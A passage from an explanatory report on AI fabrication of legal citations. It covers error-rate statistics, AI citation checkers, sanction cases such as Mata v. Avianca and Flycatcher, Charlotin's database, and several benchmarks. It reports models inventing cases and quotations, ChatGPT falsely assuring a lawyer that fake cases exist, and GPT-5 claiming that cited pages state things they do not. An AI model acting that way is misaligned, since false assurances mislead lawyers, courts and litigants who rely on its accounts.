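A rate per citation also gives a very different impression from a rate per document. If a model invents each citation with probability p, the chance that a single citation is genuine is 1 − p, and the chance that all n citations in a document are genuine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one invention is therefore

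1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of citations are invented, independently of one another, a document with 20 citations has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one invented citation. With five citations, the chance is 23%. A model can therefore invent a smaller share of its citations and still produce more faulty documents if it also starts citing more.

The formula assumes that fabrications are independent, and in published work they often aren't. İlter's 50 papers had about 180 checkable references each, of which 0.14% were fabricated. If the fabrications had been independent, about 11 of the papers should have contained at least one. But 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so at most four papers were affected. This clustering would be expected if only a few authors pasted in unchecked references. The formula is more reasonable for documents that one model writes from similar prompts,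 though an obscure topic can still lead the model to fabricate several references in one document.

### How precise is the rate?

Clustering also affects the margin of error. Topaz and colleagues classified 24,518 responses, all about the same 69 passages. If a passage is about an obscure finding, most models will fail on it, and a model that fails once will probably fail again when the researchers repeat the prompt. Ten failures on one passage are therefore much weaker evidence about models in general than one failure on each of ten passages.

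To allow for this, the researchers drew 69 passages at random from the original 69, putting each one back before the next draw, so some could come up more than once and others not at all. They included all the responses for each passage drawn and computed the sample's fabrication rate. They repeated this process 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of those rates is the confidence interval. The overall fabrication rate was 55.4%, with an interval from 50.2% to 60.5%.

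The usual formula, which treats all 24,518 responses as independent, would have given an interval of about 54.8% to 56.0%, roughly an eighth as wide. The responses carry about as much information as 360 independent ones would. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* resampled its 144 claims in the same way. Naser's interval for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 55.6% to 58.0%, is almost exactly what the formula for independent citations gives, so it is probably too narrow. No interval of this kind accounts for the choice of cutoff, which moved the same model's rate by 34 percentage points.

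### How well do AI checkers find bad citations?

Checking citations by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models to do it. LePhantomCite, a dataset for this task, has 1,300 excerpts. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, to avoid chatbot-written text, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are model-generated statements about what a case decided, which they checked against Westlaw. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

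They tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, alone and as agents. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions, choosing each one in light of the last. In this test, agents could look up citations on CourtListener, search the web and read opinions, for up to 30 steps. After each step, the agent updated a record of which items were correct, false or still pending.

GPT-5 did best. As an agent it had a recall of 82.8%, meaning that it flagged 82.8% of the errors, compared with 63.1% when it worked alone. Its F1 score was 60.5%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flags that are right:

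F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.605 × 0.828) / (1.656 − 0.605) ≈ 0.477

Liu and colleagues report 47.6%, and the small difference is due to rounding. So more than half of the agent's flags were false alarms.

Precision would probably be lower on a real brief, where errors are less common than in LePhantomCite, in which about a quarter of the citations contain one. If only 5% of a brief's citations had errors, and the agent's recall and false-alarm rate on sound citations stayed the same, roughly one flag in eight would be right, and someone would have to check them all. The estimate is rough because one citation can produce several flags.

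GPT-5's recall varied by type of error. It caught 100% of nonexistent cases, 97.1% of mismatched names, 84.0% of misrepresented content and 82.6% of misquotations, but only 18.2% of wrong pages. The perfect score on nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers created them by changing the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value, as in the fourth series of the California Reporter in the table. They also did not alter any citation that CourtListener lacked. An invented Westlaw number in an ordinary format would be much harder to tell from a real one.

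The test set included 129 real citations that CourtListener lacked. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. Weaker agents tended to treat a missing record as proof that the citation was fabricated. In one case, when CourtListener had no record of "1996 WL 451054", GPT-5 instead searched the web and found a court document in a civil rights archive that gave the same number and party.

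GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and stronger models have come out since, so a current agent might do better. The 30-step limit also caused some of the misses. GPT-5 reached it in 36.7% of its runs, and running out of steps caused a quarter of the errors the researchers traced when they analyzed its misses. More steps would help, at a higher cost, but they wouldn't supply page numbers that free databases don't have.

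### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, avoided the problem of access by putting the cited text in the prompt. The study took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some so that they no longer supported their sentences. In the easiest version, Verma swapped in a case from an unrelated document. In a harder one, the replacement came from elsewhere in the same document, so it was likely to be on a related subject. In the hardest, only the page number changed. The prompt included the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole cited document if the citation named no page, and the model had to decide whether the citation supported the claim.

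Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 caught 55.5% and 77.0% of the wrong pages, respectively, far better than its 18.2% in LePhantomCite. Missing page numbers therefore probably explain much of the earlier failure, though the tasks differ in other ways. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 was given the page in Verma's test and still missed many of the errors.

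Some of the misses may not be errors, though this doesn't account for most of the gap. Legal analysts who labelled 23 citations from each source agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A randomly chosen page of the right case will also sometimes support the claim by chance.

Verma's analysis of GPT-5's mistakes suggests that it often accepted a page because it was on the right general subject. In one example, an opinion quoted a case for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence about context that was not there. In about two-thirds of the misses, its explanation likewise cited an express statement that the page did not contain. Among misses where the original text contained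 a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a plain text search would have exposed most of these errors.

Verma then told the models to check for quoted words, and not to claim that a page expressly stated something unless it did. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of sound citations, up from 11.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 77.9% of wrong pages, up from 59.2%, but rejected three times as many sound citations as before. The instruction made the models reject more citations overall, both good and bad, and only partly improved their ability to tell the two apart.

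Developers are also building support checks for scientific papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that downloads the cited papers, compares them with the claims that cite them, and then checks whether those papers' own references exist. If its underlying model makes mistakes like GPT-5's, the tool will sometimes invent support for a claim and approve it. That would be stronger evidence about the model's honesty than inventing support from memory, because the model would have had access to the source.

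## What do invented cases in court filings show?

Court filings show what happens to invented citations outside research settings. A lawyer or litigant wants authority that will help them win, and the opponent has good reason to check it. When a cited authority turns out not to exist, the judge often writes a ruling on how the citation got into the filing.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

UNC Law Library calls *Mata* the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers needed cases to support the argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline.

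Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised law for about 30 years, but only in state court. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was a kind of "super search engine".

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT described cases that did not exist. This is only one conversation, but it fits Naser's finding that models cited nothing until someone asked for references.

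Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. On 15 March 2023, two weeks after the lawyers filed it, Avianca's counsel replied that they could not find most of the cited cases and named seven of them. Castel searched and could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies.

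By then or soon afterwards, Schwartz had searched for the citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and found nothing. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. The lawyers then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, describing them as what an "online database" made available.

Those excerpts contain obvious problems. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies a treaty on international flights to the crash of a domestic flight, and mentions a 1992 United bankruptcy of which Castel found no public record. LoDuca saw the excerpts before signing the affidavit that accompanied them, but testified that it never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus.

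Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May, Schwartz gave the court screenshots of these answers as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June, he said instead that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

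Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they also had to write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean when Avianca first questioned the cases, or when he asked for copies.

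### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

Three years later, in the same court, Judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed a much heavier penalty. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark suit, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking her to dismiss the claims. Two days later, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him about the citations. According to Failla's *Opinion and Order* of February 2026, MacMull had found at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted from them. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft, but MacMull refused and told the court.

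Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his response, Feldman invoked the scribes of the ancient library of Ashurbanipal and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. He used a quotation that appeared to come from Castel's ruling but came from a law firm's article about *Mata*.

While awaiting a hearing, Feldman submitted another brief with a false citation, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, on a point of New York consumer law. The address given was that of a criminal appeal. The parties, including Feldman, had already cited the case he needed, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, in earlier filings. He defended the error with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search showing a real case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.* But that case has a different address and concerns credit reporting, so the citation would count as fabricated under the rule in *Jimenez-Fogarty*.

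At the hearing, Feldman admitted that he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs and had not fully checked the citations himself. When Failla said that a quarter of its cases did not exist, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60, or 23%. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations, but the ruling does not establish which program produced them.

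Failla entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the client lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. Damages were to be decided later. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She had cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman, who practises alone, had limited ability to pay. Feldman argued that the investigation had been unnecessary, but Failla reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report an opponent's faulty citations.

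### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions from around the world. The list includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

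An entry earlier than *Mata* comes from Australia. Six weeks before Castel's ruling, an appeal court there dismissed an appeal by a man named Nash, who had represented himself and cited fictitious authorities. The court thought he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

Charlotin sorts the errors in each entry into categories, mainly fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresentations of real sources. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The lawyers admitted to only six invented decisions. The other four are probably nonexistent cases that ChatGPT cited within the text of *Varghese*, so the count covers more than the citations in the lawyers' brief.

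Fabricated citations are the most common error, but filings also often misrepresent real cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict classed 53% of 3,609 errors as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a count by matter from Charlotin's database, in which 933 of 2,203 matters (42%) involved someone citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The 26% and 42% figures are compatible because one filing can contain several kinds of error.

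The database held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Demir counted 2,203 on 19 October. Between those last two dates, it grew by an average of about five cases a day.

The running total would rise even in a quarter with fewer decisions, and it also rises when Charlotin adds old ones, so its growth doesn't show that courts are issuing more of these decisions each month. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reported new research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Recent quarters may look low at first, though, because some decisions take time to find.

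Most entries come from the United States. In June 2026, the database had 1,600 entries from 35 countries. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries out of 2,184, or 68%.

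People who represented themselves account for 885 of those American entries and lawyers for 587, with one entry in both groups. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 that Vaquill counted.

Vaquill also counted the tools in the 587 lawyer entries:

| Tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
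| A product sold to lawyers | roughly 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

Some entries name more than one tool, so the rows overlap. ChatGPT appears in about half of the 117 entries that name a tool, but in fewer than one in ten of all the lawyer entries.

### Why the counts give no fabrication rate

An invented citation has to pass several stages before it reaches the database. A simple way to write this is

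entries = N × f × u × d × w

N is the number of filings that people prepare with a model, and f is the share in which the model invents a citation. Among filings with an invented citation, u is the share in which the filer fails to remove it. Of those, d is the share in which an opponent or the court notices, and w is the share of noticed cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. Someone comparing models wants to know f, but the database gives only the product of all five numbers.

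Suppose people use model A for 100,000 filings and it invents citations in 2% of them, while they use model B for 10,000 filings and it invents citations in 10%. For both models, half of the affected filings get past the filer, someone notices half of those, and a tenth of those noticed enter the database. Model A then has 50 entries and model B has 25, even though model A's fabrication rate is a fifth of model B's.

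The figures for ChatGPT and Claude have the same problem. If lawyers used ChatGPT about four times as often as Claude and everything else were equal, identical fabrication rates would produce roughly the observed 57 and 14 entries. The Straits Times reported that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than mainstream chatbots. This may be true, but we can't tell from the counts without knowing how much lawyers use each kind of tool and how carefully they check the results.

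The later stages probably remove a large share of cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations likely go unnoticed, and that judges don't mention many of the rest. Most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings usually don't appear on Westlaw, Lexis or anywhere else Charlotin could easily find them. The national totals therefore depend partly on how often courts write about the problem and publish what they write.

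These stages can also change over time. If awards like the one in *Flycatcher* encourage lawyers to check their opponents' citations, d will rise and so will the number of entries, even if models invent no more citations than before. The reported fall in 2026 could mean that models improved, that filers checked more, or that judges stopped writing about an error that had become familiar.

AI involvement is not always certain. In the 321 lawyer entries labelled "Implied", it is inferred, usually reasonably, because it is hard to see how a typing error could produce an entire nonexistent case. But lawyers sometimes deny using AI or don't explain themselves. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a Nebraska lawyer who told the state's supreme court that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake and had not used AI. The justices were not convinced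 and referred him for discipline. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Judge Gorenstein's complaint in *Jimenez-Fogarty* that the lawyer never identified the source of the fabricated citations. A wrong page number or a slightly altered quotation is weaker evidence of AI use, since Liu and colleagues found human errors in briefs that predate ChatGPT.

### Whose state of mind the courts judge

When a filing cites invented cases, judges ask whether the lawyer was dishonest. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. A lawyer who cites a case without reading it can break this rule even if they don't know the case is fake.

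Castel and Failla applied a further test, subjective bad faith, before imposing sanctions. Deliberate false statements and conscious avoidance both meet it. Conscious avoidance means being aware that something is probably true and choosing not to find out. Failla found that Feldman either knew his way of using AI would generate faulty citations or was aware of a high probability that it would. She had also warned him before his second and third filings.

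The punishment therefore depends heavily on what the filer did after someone raised the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) presents a study by Adam Feldman (not the lawyer in *Flycatcher*) of 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error, and more common when they shifted blame or gave misleading explanations. This is a correlation, and lawyers with less to hide may have found it easier to confess. But some judges have said that a lawyer's candor affected the penalty. According to Vaquill, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

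Lawyers can also break Rule 11 without being punished. In October 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and had not confirmed them. One of the cases did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that Judge Margo Brodie found a violation but declined to impose sanctions, after another judge had only warned the lawyer.

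The size of a penalty is weak evidence of how badly a model behaved, because the same invented case could lead to a warning for one lawyer and a suspension for another. Courts also have evidence about lawyers that they lack about models. Castel could compare Schwartz's two sworn explanations and question him about a search that had found nothing. Castel also had the record of Schwartz's prompts and ChatGPT's answers, but it didn't show whether anything in the model represented *Varghese* as false, and he didn't need to decide that.

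### How inventions get past experts

The filings show that models invent cases in ordinary use. Schwartz simply asked for cases and didn't try to trick the model. It is harder to say how far this applies to current models, because a decision may come months after the filing and most entries don't identify the tool or its version.

Lawyers with a lot to lose also let these errors through. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. That month the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). Some were reportedly invented passages attributed to real cases, and the firm described others as clerical. In another case, a lawyer defending Anthropic used Claude to format a citation to a real journal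 article, and the citation came out with the wrong title and authors.

Demir notes that the documented cases of fabrication include judges' own orders, and Vaquill found judges among the few American entries that name neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant. An invented citation is more serious in a judge's order than in a brief, because the order decides an issue and later litigants may cite it.

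None of this shows how often experts miss invented citations. The database leaves out every lawyer who looked up a case, found nothing and deleted it. In the two New York cases, the people who looked found the problem quickly. Avianca's lawyers reported it within two weeks and MacMull within two days. Most of the failures in those cases happened because people didn't look up the citations or explained away an empty search, not because the inventions could withstand a check.

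Liu and colleagues point out that people who represent themselves lack access to commercial legal databases for checking citations and often don't know that AI can fabricate cases. Free databases are only a partial substitute because their coverage has gaps.

Relying on a model to check its own work is also risky. In a personal injury case in Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft that Claude had written for a lawyer, according to The Straits Times. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

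## How often do general-purpose models invent case law?

Researchers use experiments to measure how often models invent cases, because court filings don't show the rate. They give several models the same prompts and check the citations that come back. Error rates range from zero to nearly 100% and depend as much on the task as on the model.

### Questions about random federal cases

Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on models that are now obsolete. Their January 2024 preprint covered GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, with hallucination rates ranging from 69% for GPT-3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. The version published that June added GPT-4, which had the lowest rate, 58%.

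These rates pool the nine kinds of question that had an answer in a database, and many of the errors are not fabricated citations. Most questions gave the model the name and citation of a real case and asked for a fact about it. When asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, the models were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked to name a case that the opinion cites, GPT-4 was wrong at least 83% of the time, but a wrong answer could be a real case that the opinion doesn't cite.

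The preprint also excludes refusals, while the published version counts them as non-hallucinations. Refusals were rare overall, but they seem to have made a large difference when GPT-3.5 was asked for the citation of a named district court case. Its error rate on that question was 99.6% in the preprint and 70.2% in the published version. If both figures come from the same responses, the model declined about 30% of the time and was wrong almost every time it answered.

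With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's error rate on citations was 68.9% for Supreme Court cases but only 27.0% for district court cases, which are much more obscure. Refusals may also explain this gap, since GPT-4 probably declined more often when it didn't know the case, as an honest model should.

Across questions with answers in a database, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Part of this gap comes from the citation format. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in the reporter abbreviated "U.S.", so the citation identifies the court, whereas a Federal Supplement citation could belong to any of 94 district courts. But a case's prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's cases by how central they are in the network of citations between opinions, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate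 dropped sharply above the 90th percentile. The models also did better on cases from the 1950s and 1960s than on the oldest and newest ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account that models get a fact wrong when it rarely appears in the training data.

The comparison between regions is less reliable. The models performed about average on the D.C. Circuit in the preprint, but worse there than on any other appeals court in the published version.

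For the other five kinds of question, the labels were based on whether a model's answers contradicted each other, not on looking up the correct answer. Liu and colleagues later used Westlaw to check 300 of the models' statements about what a case had decided. The original labels had cleared 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the cleared statements were wrong. These errors were missed because the model had given consistent answers.

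### Questions with a false premise

Dahl and colleagues also asked models what year the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it never overruled, and about dissents by judges who hadn't dissented. In the preprint, PaLM 2 accepted the false premise every time. GPT-3.5 gave a year for 82% of the imaginary overrulings. It accepted 39% of the imaginary dissents in the Supreme Court and 78% of those in the appeals courts.

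Llama 2 accepted at most 3% of the false premises, but often because it said that the case or judge did not exist, although all of them were real. When asked separately whether a case existed, it denied practically every real case once the prompt included worked examples. A test made only of false premises would give a model a high score for denying that real cases exist.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

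Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks closer to those of lawyers and litigants. They collected filings that contained invented citations, wrote prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight models. One prompt describes a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she be required to pay court fees. Each model had been the default for free ChatGPT users, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

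The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated, meaning that the case did not exist or its name did not match its address. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best earlier model exaggerates the change somewhat, but the increase is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each new model invents fewer cases.

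The rates could be too high or too low. The prompts come from filings that already contained a faulty citation, so they are probably harder than the average legal request. But the check passes any real case, even one that doesn't support the argument.

The models also differed in which cases they cited. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 citations in other decisions. For the GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. Citing obscure cases, which models are less accurate about, can't fully explain GPT-5.1's higher hallucination rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all and one of them had the lowest rate.

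Newer models also cite more cases per document, which matters to anyone who needs a whole brief to be clean. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3.5 puts five citations in a brief and GPT-5.1 puts in twenty. The average number of hallucinated citations per brief is then

5 × 0.25 = 1.25 for GPT-3.5

20 × 0.0657 ≈ 1.31 for GPT-5.1

So a brief with twenty citations from GPT-5.1 contains about as many bad ones, on average, as a brief with five from GPT-3.5, even though GPT-5.1's error rate per citation is much lower. If the errors are independent, the chance that a brief contains no bad citations is 0.75⁵, or 24%, for GPT-3.5 and 0.9343²⁰, or 26%, for GPT-5.1. At GPT-4o's best rate, the chance for a brief with twenty citations is 78%. If errors cluster, all three percentages would be higher, but the average number of bad citations per brief would be the same, and someone would still have to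 check twenty citations instead of five. Liu and colleagues expect that cheaper drafting will also increase the number of filings.

### Naming the cases that a court relied on

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search on 23,646 items built from 1,000 American opinions of the past decade. In the retrieval items, the model reads a lawyer's question based on one of the opinions and has to name the cases the court cited. In the completion items, it gets a few of those cases and has to supply the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both tasks, with F1 scores of 6.80 out of 100 on retrieval and 6.35 on completion.

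A citation marked wrong can still refer to a real case, so this result doesn't mean that the models invented nearly everything they cited. A question of 60 to 100 words doesn't contain enough information to identify which of many relevant cases a court cited, and a good lawyer who hadn't read the opinion would miss many of them too. The scoring is also strict about format. One answer key lists a Supreme Court case as 135 S. Ct. 1609, so a model that gave the official citation for the same case, 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit.

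Chen and colleagues also report a "Misleading Answer Rate", the share of low-scoring answers in which the model named a specific case instead of declining. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini. However, the instructions told the models to list the relevant cases directly, and some of the cases they named were real. Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and usable cases, but this qualitative audit gives no fabrication rate.

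In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues told three smaller models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. Llama-3.1-8B then declined 37% of the time, Qwen3-14B 30%, and Mistral-7B less than 2%. All three still named a case most of the time, and their accuracy stayed near zero.

The models scored much higher when checking a citation they were given. Scores ranged from 67 to 96 for judging whether a cited case was the right one, and from 41 to 76 for finding a wrong volume, page or reporter. Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than generation. This is plausible, but their scoring exaggerates the gap because wrong answers earn partial credit. On the first task, a model that approved every case would score 60. On the second, a model that always claimed to see an error and never corrected it would score 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

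Some of the wrong cases were also easy to spot. One item describes a Utah decision by name, then asks whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas case for the same principle. A model can answer by comparing the names, without knowing either case. Mistral-7B, a small model, got the highest score on this task but only 2.85 on retrieval.

### Provisions that do not exist

Trap questions ask for something that isn't there, so the only correct response is to say so. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, used them to test models on two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. One trap asks which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. No article does, because the deadline is in separate regulations. Another asks about Article 32, which Saudi Arabia has repealed.

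The benchmark has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English, and 36 are traps. The rest ask which article covers a subject, or whether a particular article covers it. Alrajeh tested three models that were free to use: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The prompt always allowed the model to answer that no such article existed or that it was unsure.

When asked which GDPR article covers a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time. For the Saudi law, they were right 7% to 40% of the time and gave a wrong article in 60% to 77% of answers. They correctly declined 89% of the trap questions about the GDPR but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. They did worst on trap questions about deadlines, fabricating an answer in six of nine responses.

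The language of the question made little difference. The models failed on the Saudi law in English too, so they probably failed because they had seen much less text about it, as with district court cases in Dahl's study. The figures are rough because usage limits on the free services held the sample to 372 of the 720 planned responses, and only 55 of those came from Gemini.

The same models could decline to answer in both cases, but they used that option well on the GDPR, which they knew, and badly on unfamiliar Saudi law. Someone who saw their caution about the GDPR and expected the same about Saudi law would be misled.

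### Why the rates can't be compared

GPT-3.5's results depend heavily on the task. The first row comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from the preprint by Dahl and colleagues. The two studies used slightly different versions of GPT-3.5, but not different enough to explain such a wide range.

| Task for GPT-3.5 | Who chose the case | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a court document that cites cases | The model | About 25% of citations |
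| Give the citation of a Supreme Court case | The researchers | 71% of answers |
| Give the citation of a district court case | The researchers | 99.6% of answers |
| Give the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it never overruled | The researchers | 82% of answers |

In a drafting test, the model chooses which cases to cite, so it can use only cases it has learned, whereas in a recall test researchers pick the case, often at random, and most cases are obscure. Suppose a model has learned the citations of 1,000 famous cases and no others. Its fabrication rate would be zero if it drafted briefs using only those cases, but it would be wrong nearly every time if researchers asked it for the citations of random cases and it always answered.

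A trap question has no right answer, so the fabrication rate on traps mainly measures how often the model declines to answer. It also depends on how tempting the researchers make the traps. Ordinary users mostly ask about laws and cases that exist, so a rate of 50% on traps doesn't mean that half of the citations the model gives them are invented.

The drafting rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to file a brief. If the test also includes questions the model could answer, traps are a better measure of honesty, because they show what the model does when it has no true answer to give.

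### Models released in 2026

The newest model Liu tested was GPT-5.1, and models have improved a great deal since then. The most recent evidence concerns statutes, not cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models in the autumn of 2026 on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Each model had to read the facts of a case, give a verdict with reasons, and cite the sections of Thai law that apply. Checking the statute book then shows whether each cited section exists.

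Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and the three Gemini 4 models together invented eight of about 12,200. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Several small open-weight models did very badly, so the test is not easy in itself. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited, mostly by naming laws that Thailand doesn't have.

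A cited section can exist and still be the wrong one. Without search, the best F1 score for matching the sections that the court relied on was 0.60, although some of the extra sections may also have been relevant. Alrajeh counted a wrong article as a fabrication even if it existed. Most of the errors on the Saudi law would not count as fabrications under the rule in *NitiBench+*, because the models usually picked another article of the same law. Much of the difference between "60% to 77%" and "zero" therefore comes from how the two papers define fabrication.

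*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) raises the more general objection that existence checks can't rank legal AI systems at all, because the measured rate depends on how complete the register is. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out citations that their records can't confirm or rule out, such as ministerial regulations, so missing records are very unlikely to explain a gap between zero and 53%. The objection is stronger for American cases, because free databases have gaps, and for small differences between models.

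Cases are also harder to cite from memory than statutes. The sections of a law are numbered in order, so a guess within the right range will usually match a real section. A case is cited by volume and page, and a wrong digit leads to a different case or to none. Near-perfect results on Thai statutes therefore don't show that models would be near-perfect on American case law. They do suggest that the best current models would invent far fewer cases than GPT-5.1 did, though GPT-5.1 did worse than a model from the year before.

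## How often do commercial legal research tools get the law or its sources wrong?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell AI research tools that connect language models to their databases of cases and statutes, so the models don't have to rely only on what they learned in training. Both companies have advertised this as a remedy for hallucination. In spring 2024, a team based mainly at Stanford tested three of these tools and found that between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support them. Few of these errors seem to have been invented cases.

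### From a question to a cited answer

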